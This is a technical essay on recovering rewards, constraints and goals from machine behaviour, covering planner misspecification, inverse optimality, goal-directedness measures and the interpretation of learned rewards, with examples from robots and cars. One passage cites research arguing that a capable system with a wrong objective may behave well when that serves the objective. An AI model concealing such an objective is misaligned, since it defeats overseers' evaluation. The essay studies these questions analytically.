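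The difference between a hard constraint and a large finite penalty matters in an investigation because a machine will accept the penalty if the stakes are high enough. A car that treats the edge of the road as a hard constraint may hit an obstacle rather than cross the edge, while a car with a finite penalty for crossing may swerve off the road.

The related field of inverse constraint learning takes the reward as known and recovers the constraint that an expert obeys while maximising it (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025). The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns a local dynamics model from safe demonstrations, then uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. If the expert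 was optimal and passed up a better trajectory, some constraint presumably ruled it out. The method can therefore collect examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to perform it. In simulated robot control tasks, it recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also learn from a fixed dataset.

The main version of this method requires the analyst to know the reward already. If the machine avoids a trajectory because of a motive missing from the assumed reward, the method will wrongly infer a constraint. This is the reverse of the pendulum error, in which a constraint was mistaken for a preference. A safety investigator usually doesn't know the reward and may not know all the constraints either.

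More demonstrations can help locate a constraint, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses active learning to reduce the number needed. Its tests include a simulated quadcopter and a physical seven-joint arm.

Robots can also infer one another's constraints. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer other agents' constraints from actions that have passed through a safety filter, a software layer that alters a planned command when it would be unsafe. The paper proves that the inference converges under certain conditions and tests it on four-legged robots. Safety filters make rewards harder to recover, because the logged command may not be the one the planner chose. Developers could avoid this problem by logging the command both before and after the filter.

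### Errors in the assumed planner

Every method for recovering a reward assumes some planner, and the assumption is never exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless given unlimited data and compares three standard assumptions. An optimal planner always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational planner is more likely to take an action the more long-run reward it would bring if the planner acted optimally afterwards. A maximum-entropy planner is similar but accounts for the randomness of its own future actions.

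| Planner the analyst assumes | Real planners for which the recovered reward ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|
| Optimal | None, even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational, with any amount of randomness |
| Maximum-entropy | Maximum-entropy, with any amount of randomness |

So an analyst who has assumed the right kind of planner does not need to know how erratic it is. If the analyst only wants a reward whose best policies are correct, the Boltzmann assumption works even for any planner that sometimes tries every action and takes the best one most often.

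Uber's braking delay falls outside even this broad class. If the reward is for avoiding collisions, braking is the best action in an emergency, but the software consistently withheld braking for one second. Methods that allow for random errors don't correct for an error that happens every time, so more logs of the same delay would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong reward.

If the analyst has the wrong dynamics model or discount factor, none of the three assumptions can guarantee that the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a nearly correct model or discount factor does not guarantee a reward function similar to the true one. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would.

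A robot can illustrate their three-state explanation for discount factors. It can go straight to its charger for no reward, or take a detour that earns 90 immediately and brings a penalty of 98 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 90 − 0.9 × 98 = 1.8, so the robot takes it. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.95 would value the same detour at 90 − 0.95 × 98 = −3.1. After seeing the robot take it, the analyst must reject the true reward and conclude that the immediate reward is larger, or the later penalty smaller, than it is. If the reward and penalty are large enough, a much smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect.

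Their example for dynamics is a grid with a slippery floor. A robot that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each movement, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to move right. If their rewards for the other directions also match, the two functions produce identical behaviour on this floor. An analyst who believes that the floor has perfect grip would think that one function rewards moving right and the other penalizes it.

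Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. In their 2024 paper, they prove that with any error in the discount factor or the dynamics model, however small, no method can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. They also prove that two almost identical policies can come from reward functions nearly 1 apart.

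The example behind the last result need not worry someone investigating a competent machine, because it depends on nearly random behaviour, which a competent machine does not show. Under a noisy planner, a tiny reward and its exact opposite both produce nearly random behaviour, so the two policies are almost the same. Requiring the reward function to have a certain size does not rule this out, since shaping can add the size without affecting behaviour.

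Skalse and Abate also note that all these results concern the worst case. A large error for one pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if the error would be small for most others. Their proofs often rely on functions that a short list of features could not express. This may be why the study of the simulated five-link walker still identified the most important part of the cost when its model's legs were 10% too heavy.

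However, a short feature list helps only if the true reward can be written in terms of those features, and an investigator looking for an unintended objective cannot assume this.

### Why behaviour cannot separate planner from reward

These results assume that the analyst has a planner in mind and may be slightly wrong about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming any particular planner. They were writing about people, whose mistakes are often systematic. Their argument runs as follows:

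1. Behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward function. To explain a policy, an observer has to find a pair that produces it.
2. The observer is allowed to know the environment and the complete policy, so further observation cannot help.
3. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. One that ignores its reward and always outputs that policy will do. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all.
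4. The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest pair. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
5. Any pair that explains the policy can generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, which puts them among the simplest.
6. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best leaves behaviour unchanged and adds very little code. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.
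7. The explanation people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

The machine on a line shows what the absurd pairs look like. All four of these pairs cover 80% of the distance to zero:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best push | Penalizes squared distance and squared effort, 4 to 1 |
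| Always covers 80% of the distance, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Chooses the push with the highest immediate reward | 1 for covering 80% of the distance, 0 for anything else |
| Chooses the worst push | Rewards squared distance and squared effort, 4 to 1 |

Amin and Singh's experiments would not settle the matter, because they rely on the machine acting optimally in every environment. The goal of the machine in the last row is to be far from zero, but it fails every time and would fail in any environment the experimenter built.

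The first six steps are hard to dispute, apart from a technicality that Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. They reply that any sensible language can express the absurd pairs briefly.

The seventh step is only a conjecture. The evidence for it is that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating human preferences from human errors. This is reasonable evidence about people, but it applies poorly to a machine that minimises a written cost, because the shortest description of the machine's policy may well be its actual solver and cost function. The true explanation would then be among the simplest, but the absurd ones would be only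 a few lines longer, and that difference is too small for a safety verdict to depend on.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs **normative assumptions**, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational, that do not come from the observations. They do not conclude that inferring rewards is hopeless. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want, and a few may be enough. For example, the paper mentions research that starts by assuming a nearly rational planner and then adjusts it to fit systematic mistakes. Treating every departure from the best trajectory as random, as the driving studies do, is also a normative assumption.

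### Machines whose code is available

The argument applies to behaviour alone, and an investigator may have much more evidence than that. Suppose a car's software contains a cost function and a search routine, and the developer supplies the code, a simulator and the perception output. The investigator can read in the code whether the routine looks for the lowest cost or the highest, which rules out the reversed pair. A planner that ignores its reward would drive exactly as before if the investigator doubled the weight on headway and reran the simulator, so a change in the driving rules out that planner. Rerunning the simulator with a corrected list of detected objects shows which actions were due to false beliefs, and rerunning it without the software's braking limit shows which were due to the limit.

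These results are still only behaviour, and some strange planner would fit them too. But the investigator now needs only the modest assumption that part of the program is a cost function if it is labelled as one and affects driving as one should. Nobody can run the same tests on a human driver, so this ambiguity remains a much more serious problem for studies of human driving.

Code does not always show whether a behavior reflects a goal or a planning error. The code behind Uber's one-second delay fits two descriptions. The car's goal may have been to avoid collisions, with the delay a flaw in its planner, or to avoid both collisions and needless emergency braking, with the delay a way of trading one against the other. Uber's stated reason fits the second description better, but whether the delay was a flaw depends on what the car was supposed to do, and an investigator has to learn that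 from people.

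## Whether a controller with no written objective has a goal

An investigator who has a machine's code can look for the part that works as a cost function, but many machines have no such part. A simple lane-keeping system may multiply the car's distance from the lane centre by a fixed number and steer by the result. A neural network that learned to drive by copying people turns camera images into steering angles without scoring alternatives. Other cars run several modules, one of which takes over in emergencies, and no single cost function covers them all.

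Inverse optimal control will usually return weights even for a controller with no written objective. An analyst who reports that a feedback loop penalizes distance four times as heavily as effort might only be summarizing the log. The analyst might also be predicting how the machine will behave in new conditions, or making a claim about something inside it, and either of these needs more evidence than a good fit.

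### Kalman's question

Kalman's question of 1964, when a linear feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic cost, has a short answer for a machine that moves along a line. Suppose its position x changes at the rate

dx/dt = a·x + u

where u is the push. If a is 0, the machine stays where it is unless something pushes it. If a is 1, it runs away from zero by itself, like a broom balanced on a palm. The controller pushes with u = −k·x, where k is the **gain**, and the candidate cost is the total over time of q·x² + r·u².

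Call the lowest possible remaining cost from position x p·x². Under the best push, the cost paid at each moment equals the rate at which the remaining cost falls:

q·x² + r·u² + 2p·x·(a·x + u) = 0

The left side is smallest when u = −(p/r)·x, so the gain k is p/r. Substituting this into the equation gives

q/r = k·(k − 2a)

In the first example, a = 0 and u = −2x, and the formula gives q/r = 4. This controller is therefore optimal for a cost function that weights squared distance four times as heavily as squared effort. An engineer might have picked a gain of 2 without ever writing that function, because it halves the error in about a third of a second.

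With a = 1 and a gain of 1.5, the controller works, since the position shrinks at a rate of 0.5·x, but the formula gives q/r = −0.75. That cost would reward the machine for being far from zero, although the machine always returns there. No cost with q ≥ 0 fits, because any such cost gives this machine an optimal gain of at least 2.

Kalman's general condition concerns how the feedback loop responds to oscillations. Imagine cutting the wire between controller and motor, feeding the motor an oscillating signal, and recording what the controller sends back. For a stable linear controller with a single command, the rule is optimal for some cost of this kind only if the difference between the sent and returned signals is at least as large as the sent signal, at every frequency ω:

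|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1, where here L(iω) = k/(iω − a)

The square of the left side is (ω² + (k − a)²)/(ω² + a²). For the first controller this is (ω² + 4)/ω², which is always above 1. For the second it is (ω² + 0.25)/(ω² + 1), which is always below 1.

The second controller's failure has physical effects. If a steady extra push of 1 acts on its motor, the machine settles at x = 2, where the controller pushes back with 3. The net push is 2 in the opposite direction, so the feedback has doubled the size of the disturbance. The controller also has little margin for a weak motor. Halving its gain to 0.75 makes the machine unstable, whereas a gain of 2 or more still stabilizes it after any reduction of less than half.

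### Allowing more kinds of cost

Failing Kalman's test does not show that a controller lacks a goal, because the test covers only costs on distance and effort. The gain of 1.5 is optimal for a different cost:

(x + u)² + 0.25·x²

Since x + u is the machine's velocity, this cost penalizes speed and distance from zero. An analyst whose feature list included speed would find this ordinary goal, but would find no sensible goal if the list included effort instead.

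Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, prove that if the cost may include products of position and push, every linear rule that stabilizes a linear machine is optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive everywhere except at rest on the target. Infinitely many such costs fit each rule. Rules that fail to stabilize the machine are never optimal for a cost of this kind. So reporting that a linear controller optimizes some quadratic cost, without restricting the features, conveys only that the controller stabilizes the machine.

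One of their proofs starts with a cost that only penalizes departures from the existing rule. For the gain of 1.5, this cost is (u + 1.5·x)². The proof then converts it into a more conventional-looking cost with the same optimal rule.

An engineer with a well-tuned linear controller may want to add limits, such as a maximum steering angle, by switching to software that minimises a cost subject to constraints. For this purpose, Zanon and Bemporad construct a cost that makes the new software behave exactly like the old controller until it reaches a limit. At the limit, behaviour starts to depend on which of the matching costs was chosen. The old controller's log cannot determine that choice, which the engineer makes when installing the new software.

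The same construction extends beyond linear machines. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) gives a family of control laws for a simple wheeled robot and, for each law, a cost that it minimises. The cost uses the same mathematical function as the control law. Its penalty on forward speed grows without limit as the robot nears its target, which discourages the robot from leaving again. Such a cost can help engineers prove that a controller is robust, but it can't explain why the controller behaves as it does, because they derived the cost from the controller.

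### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view would allow us to attribute a goal to a controller that has no written objective. He held that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system when treating it as a rational agent helps us predict it, an approach he called the **intentional stance**. The alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict the system's behavior from the laws of physics and how it is built.

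*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares descriptions of a system's goal with descriptions of its mechanism in several cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, so physics explains its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is a very short description.

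By this standard, a lane-keeping rule such as u = −2x is close to the thermostat, because the cost function is no shorter than the rule. A driving network with millions of weights is closer to AlphaGo, and a reward function that predicted its behavior well would be much shorter than the list of weights.

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They consider two families of explanation for a log: agents, which choose actions to reach a goal, and devices, which map inputs directly to actions. If both families are equally plausible beforehand, then

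P(agent | log) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability that the family assigns to the recorded actions. They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid. The agents pursued one of four coloured balloons, with occasional errors. The devices chose each move from the last move and whatever was in the cell ahead. The table shows −ln M, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7:

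| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. Even the slow route favours an agent, because a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to reach that balloon.

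The wall result depends on the list of goals. None of the four candidate goals was to stay near a wall, and adding that goal might have reversed the verdict. The choice of devices matters too. If any computer program counts as a device, one device is a program that computes the best route to the balloon and takes it. Orseau and colleagues point out that the device family can then never lose by more than the penalty for describing that program. They suggest also penalizing explanations for computing time, which weakens this advantage.

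### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but replace the verdict with a score. Their **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, or MEG, measures how much better a candidate goal predicts a machine's actions than random guessing does:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(action | state) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the machine's decisions. The policy π_β is the most random one that achieves a given level of success at the goal. Raising β makes the policy more consistent. Choosing the best β removes the need to assume a level of competence in advance. It also keeps the score unchanged when the reward is doubled, unlike in driving studies that fix β at 1.

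Their example of a mouse looking for cheese can be adapted to a lane-keeping controller. Suppose a car is equally likely to have drifted left or right of the lane centre, and the controller can steer left or right. The candidate goal gives +1 for steering towards the centre and −1 for steering away. The controller steers towards the centre 80% of the time.

For this goal, π_β steers towards the centre with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). The best fit is β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A controller that always steered towards the centre would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a random controller would score 0.

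A controller that always steered away from the lane centre would also score 0.69, because the score reflects how strongly behaviour depends on the centre. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by a sign would distinguish seeking the centre from avoiding it. Scores also rise with the number of decisions and options, so they are comparable only between controllers doing the same task.

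The score depends on which variable the analyst treats as the target. Any controller without randomness gets the maximum score if the target is its own steering, by the same trick as the cost (u + 1.5·x)². MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over results, such as the car's position. But the score can be misleadingly low if the analyst doesn't measure the result the machine pursues.

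Easy goals give low scores as well. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the researchers enlarged the goal area and computed the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell because more policies would have succeeded by chance. When they used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the policy's behaviour, the score stayed high, since the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to pursue only those. Similarly, a car that stays within a very wide lane on a straight road gives little evidence that it is trying to do so. If it always keeps to one narrow strip, staying in that strip gets a higher MEG score than staying in the lane, even if any position in the lane would have satisfied the car's developers.

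MEG is also poor at distinguishing ends from means. If steering affects the risk of a crash only through the car's position, then by MacDermott and colleagues' theorem the controller scores at least as high for position as for crashes, provided the analyst considers every possible reward function for each. A high score for lane position therefore does not show that the controller values position for its own sake.

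To compute the score, the analyst needs the log and also has to run other policies in the machine's environment or a simulator to find out what pursuing the goal would look like there.

### Criticism of the measures

A machine may pursue a goal badly because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what its abilities allow. A score of 0 means random performance, and 1 means full use of those abilities. The study concerns language models stacking blocks, but the idea also applies to cars. A lane-keeping system will wander if its camera-based estimate of the lane centre is off by 20 centimetres, yet it could score 1 if it steers as well as that estimate allows. The evaluator has to specify the task first, so the score measures how fully a machine pursues a given goal but does not identify an unknown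 one.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of its objections is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the same log from a lane-keeping controller can fit the goal of reaching the lane centre, the midpoint between two painted lines, or the centre only while the road is dry.

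They also object that MEG treats a machine as acting alone in an environment that does not respond strategically. When two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. With standard methods, the computation for such cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit for cars, because each driver's best move in merging traffic also depends on what the other drivers do.

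Another of their examples, a mouse that ends up in a black hole whatever it does, is less damaging. Random movement gets the mouse there as well as any plan. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a machine scores 0 for any result it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how the analyst models influence, and that all behaviours are tied where 0 is the only possible score. A tie seems right for a measure of evidence, since behaviour that makes no difference to a result can't reveal whether the machine was pursuing it.

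Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and they recommend observing groups of agents in realistic simulations instead. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Two candidate goals can still lead to different predictions about the same car, and an investigator can compare them without a definition of goals that suits every machine.

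### Looking inside the machine

A stricter view is that a machine has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal. Cruise control usually meets this standard because it stores a set speed, and changing that number changes the car's speed. The rule u = −2·(x − target), with a stored target of zero, also meets it, because an engineer could find and edit the target. The rule u = −2x behaves identically but doesn't meet the standard, because it stores no target.

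*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a proposed test of intentionality whose lowest level for purpose is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." The rule u = −2x belongs at that level. But the description combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. AlphaGo's policy network reacts to the current board, for example, but that doesn't settle whether it represents winning.

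The main argument for examining a controller's internals is that good behaviour can have several causes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well when doing so serves that objective. This concern applies less to a lane-keeping rule with one gain than to a large network that can plan.

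Finding the representation is difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether other classifiers could identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

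They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly and can implement the same goal in many ways. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because the classifiers were given raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's were given activity, and very different weights can produce the same output activity. The networks also only sorted points into classes and did not act on anything.

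Their conceptual objection is stronger. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. Similarly, a lane-keeping network might represent a bright stripe on a dark surface. Looking inside the network would reveal this representation, but the investigator would still need to know about roads to see that following the stripe usually keeps a car in its lane, and that a strip of fresh tar shining in the sun might mislead the network.

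### Networks trained on a reward or on human driving

Developers who train a network on a reward have a written objective, but the network may not contain it. The reward affects the network only during training, when an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. After training, the network can drive a car without computing the reward.

Suppose the developers reward a network for staying near the lane centre, in a simulator where every lane is 3.5 metres wide. A policy that keeps 1.75 metres from the right-hand line gets the same reward as one that finds the centre. On a road with 3-metre lanes, the first policy drives 25 centimetres left of centre, which is a small case of goal misgeneralisation. A log from the simulator perfectly fits both a reward for staying near the centre and a reward for keeping 1.75 metres from the line. The developers' reward is a reasonable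 first guess at the network's goal because training favoured behaviour that scores well on it, but the fit mostly confirms that training succeeded.

A network that copies human driving is tied even less directly to a driving goal. Its developers typically penalize differences between its steering and a person's, and that penalty need not include terms for lanes or collisions. If the network copies the person well, the reward recovered from its driving will resemble whatever reward fits the person's driving.

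As in the one-step example, the difference can appear when the physics changes. Suppose a person drives the first machine on a line with u = −2x because they weigh distance and effort 4 to 1, and a network learns the same rule. If the machine then becomes unstable, with dx/dt = x + u, the person would raise the gain to about 3.2. Unless its training included such cases, the network may keep a gain of 2, which still brings the machine back to zero. An analyst who fits a cost to the network's new log gets q/r = 0 instead of 4, even though the network's rule has not changed. The fitted cost now penalizes only effort, on the condition that the machine eventually reaches zero.

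MacDermott and colleagues suggest separating true goals from spurious ones in a similar way, by checking which still predict behaviour after an intervention. This is probably the most useful meaning of "goal" for safety work, because the investigator wants to know what the machine will work towards in conditions the log does not cover.

### Machines that switch between modules

A stack of modules can fail this test even if each module passes it. For example, a car might control the error x between its actual gap and a target gap, with dx/dt = u. Its normal module uses a gain of 1, which is optimal for q/r = 1. When the error is large, an emergency module takes over with a gain of 4, which is optimal for q/r = 16.

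Suppose the log has 99 readings with an error of 1 and one reading with an error of 10. The single gain that best fits all the pushes, by least squares, is

(99·1²·1 + 10²·4)/(99·1² + 10²) = 499/199 ≈ 2.5

This corresponds to q/r of about 6.3, which describes neither module. It predicts corrections two and a half times too strong in normal driving and much too weak in an emergency. The one emergency reading contributes about half the total weight because least squares weights large errors heavily. Without that reading, the fit would be perfect, with no sign of a second module.

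A more flexible reward can fit both modules exactly. If effort costs u², the analyst can set the penalty at each position to the square of the car's push there. The penalty is then x² for small errors and 16·x² for large ones, with a jump where the emergency module takes over. The same method works for any rule that always moves this car towards zero, so the fit is no evidence that one objective governs the stack.

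Even this trick fails if the emergency module stays in control for two seconds after the danger has passed. The car then responds to the same error in two different ways, depending on which module is active, so no penalty on position alone can explain both responses. The analyst has to include the active module in the state.

Orseau and colleagues' grid experiments included a triangle that changed goals, heading for one balloon and then another. On this log, an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than a device at 64.5, while an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3. An analyst who assumed a single goal would therefore conclude that the triangle had none, whereas allowing for switches would lead to the conclusion that it had two. Their model treats switches as rare and unpredictable, but a car's override has a trigger that its developers wrote and could disclose.

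If the log identifies the active module, the analyst can fit each module separately. But these fits leave out the rule that transfers control between modules, which may determine how the car behaves when it matters most. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was such a rule. It would not appear as a weight in a cost function fitted to the car's normal driving.

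## Explaining behaviour with a recovered reward function

An investigator who fits a reward function to a car's log might report that the car braked because it puts a large weight on headway. As with a cost fitted to a feedback loop, that could be a summary, a counterfactual or a claim about the mechanism, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Meaning for the braking car | Test |
|---|---|---|
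| Summary | The braking follows the pattern that a large weight on headway would produce | Check whether the recovered reward reproduces driving that the analyst left out of the fit |
| Counterfactual | With a longer gap, the car would not have braked | Run the car or its software with a longer gap |
| Mechanism | The software scores headway, and the score changed its choice | Alter the score inside the software and see whether the car still brakes |

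A log alone can support a summary. It can also support a counterfactual if it contains similar moments with longer gaps; otherwise, someone has to run the machine. Nobody can establish the mechanism without access to the software.

### Explanations from weights

If the recovered reward is a weighted sum, the analyst can explain a choice by comparing it with an alternative, feature by feature. In the earlier braking example, one adjustment gave weights of 0.73 on delay and 1.54 on braking effort. Braking late would have reduced the delay penalty by 0.73, for one unit of delay, and increased the effort penalty by 3.08, for two units of effort. On this account, the driver braked gently because the extra effort outweighed the time saved.

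Unfortunately, another reward function that fits equally well can give a different breakdown. Two of the costs that fit the machine on a line produce the same push of −0.8 from a distance of 1, but they divide up its cost differently:

| Cost function | Distance | Effort | Position times push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2·x′² + u² | 0.13 | 0.64 | none | 0.77 |
| 3.2·x′² + 2u² + 2xu | 0.13 | 1.28 | −1.60 | −0.19 |

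The log is equally consistent with two explanations of the machine's behaviour. An analyst using the upper cost would say that the machine accepts some effort to get close to zero, while one using the lower cost would say that it earns a large reward for pushing towards zero.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) suggest converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before trying to read it. They found that the simplified versions were often much easier to understand. However, the simplest equivalent is not necessarily the one the machine uses.

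Analysts can also test whether a term belongs in the explanation by fitting the reward with and without it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) does this for courtesy, using recordings of human drivers whose true rewards were unknown. The cost function with a courtesy term reproduced their driving better than the one without it. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' predictions got worse when they left out the feature for effects on others.

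Such a result supports saying that people drive as if they cared about others. But a driver who avoids cutting in because she fears being hit from behind would produce much the same data. Separating the two motives would require situations in which a manoeuvre inconveniences the other driver without endangering the driver who makes it.

### Reading a neural reward

When the recovered reward function is a neural network, the analyst first has to work out what the network responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried this in small simulated worlds where they knew the true reward. They trained their networks to predict that reward directly, which should be easier than inferring it from behaviour.

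In one of these worlds, an agent moves around a grid towards a goal block in one of two corners. The network received images from before and after each move. The true rule gives a reward of 1 if the agent has just covered a goal that was visible in the earlier image. The researchers measured how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel and found that it depended little on the earlier image. They guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 1 whenever no goal is visible after the move. This rule works on the training data because an agent standing on the goal hides it.

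The researchers tested the guess with images that would never occur naturally. The network output almost 1 when they removed the goal, and almost 0 when they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two.

The network had learned the wrong rule, but agents trained on it behaved well, even in a new world with two goals. Its output there was still slightly higher when the agent stood on a goal. The researchers point out that the network would fail badly if the world contained an object that deleted all the goals, because agents would head for that object instead.

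Sensitivity maps and invented inputs can reveal what a recovered reward function computes, but a large change in its output may have no effect on behaviour, while a small change may alter the best action. Michaud and colleagues also tried several more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients, but these performed poorly.

### The Cassie study

A study of a walking robot ran into the same difficulty with integrated gradients. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Infer and Adapt*, worked with a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. They first trained a neural network to make Cassie follow a reference walk that they had calculated from the robot's geometry. Its written reward was

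r = c₁·e^(−joint error) + c₂·e^(−position error) + c₃·e^(−orientation error)

The errors are the differences between the robot and the reference walk in joint angles, centre of mass and pelvis orientation. Each reward term is largest when the robot matches the reference exactly.

The researchers then recorded this controller's walking and used a maximum-entropy method to recover a reward function, represented by a second neural network. They trained a new controller together with the recovered reward. Its walking looked the same as the original's, and it scored 482.9 per run, compared with 447.2 for the original. If those scores use the written tracking reward, as they appear to, the recovered reward at least favoured walking that also scored well under the written one.

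The researchers used **integrated gradients** to find out what the recovered reward depended on. This method moves the inputs from a neutral baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each input changes the output along the way. When they applied it directly to the recovered reward, it gave no meaningful results, which they put down to how nonlinear the network was.

They therefore trained a simpler network to imitate the recovered reward. Its inputs included quantities missing from the robot's state, such as the force on each foot. The network was monotone, meaning its output could never fall when an input rose. Integrated gradients now ranked four features highest: the sideways velocity of the centre of mass, the pitch of the pelvis, and the forces on the left and right feet. The researchers found this ranking intuitive because several of the features rise and fall with each step.

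However, the researchers never compared the recovered reward with the one they had written. They compared the scores of two controllers, and very different reward functions can produce the same walk. They could have fed the same states and actions into both functions and measured the agreement with a distance such as EPIC, which Michaud and colleagues recommend when the true reward is known. This opportunity was rare, and they had it because they were studying a machine whose reward they had written themselves.

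Even a rough comparison with the written reward raises doubts about the ranking. The written reward includes pelvis orientation but has no term for foot force or velocity. Foot force and velocity may have scored highly because they indicate which part of a step the robot is in, or because the recovered reward treats a means of staying on the reference walk as an end. The monotone network is also a strange choice for this reward, because each term in the written reward peaks at the reference and falls on both sides, a shape that a function that can never fall cannot copy. The paper gives no figure for how closely the simpler network matched the recovered reward.

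The method's treatment of time may have caused a further error. The researchers chose to maximise average reward, without a discount factor, because they say a mismatched factor can badly distort the result. But they had trained the original controller with a discount factor of 0.99.

The recovered reward did prove useful for training. The researchers made new controllers learn to walk on rough ground, using either a hand-made reward for speed, staying upright and saving effort, or the same reward plus the recovered one:

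| Terrain | Hand-made reward (m/s) | With the recovered reward (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly perturbed | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Gradually perturbed | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gravel | 0.41 | 0.91 |

But the faster robot drifted sideways and began to hop, with both feet briefly off the ground at each step. The researchers then added terms that kept the pelvis and the velocity close to the reference walk, and the hopping lessened. They take this as support for their ranking of features. I find it weak, because following a stable walk more closely would probably steady a robot whatever the ranking was. They did not try adding low-ranked features for comparison, or the original written reward, which might have done just as well as the recovered one.

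The recovered reward summarises Cassie's walk on flat ground and helps to train other walkers. For the experiments on rough ground, the researchers trained new controllers instead of running the original one, so the results do not test how the original would behave on that terrain.

### Showing what another path would score

An analyst can show people two paths and the reward for each instead of ranking features. If driving straight earns 4 and swerving earns 2, a person might guess that the function penalizes swerving or getting close to the next lane. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a way to choose the second path automatically.

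Their method takes part of a recorded trajectory and searches for an alternative from the same starting state. It prefers alternatives that

- earn a clearly different reward
- stay close to the original path
- differ from earlier examples
- start at a moment when the choice of action matters
- are plausible for an agent that pursues the reward
- are short

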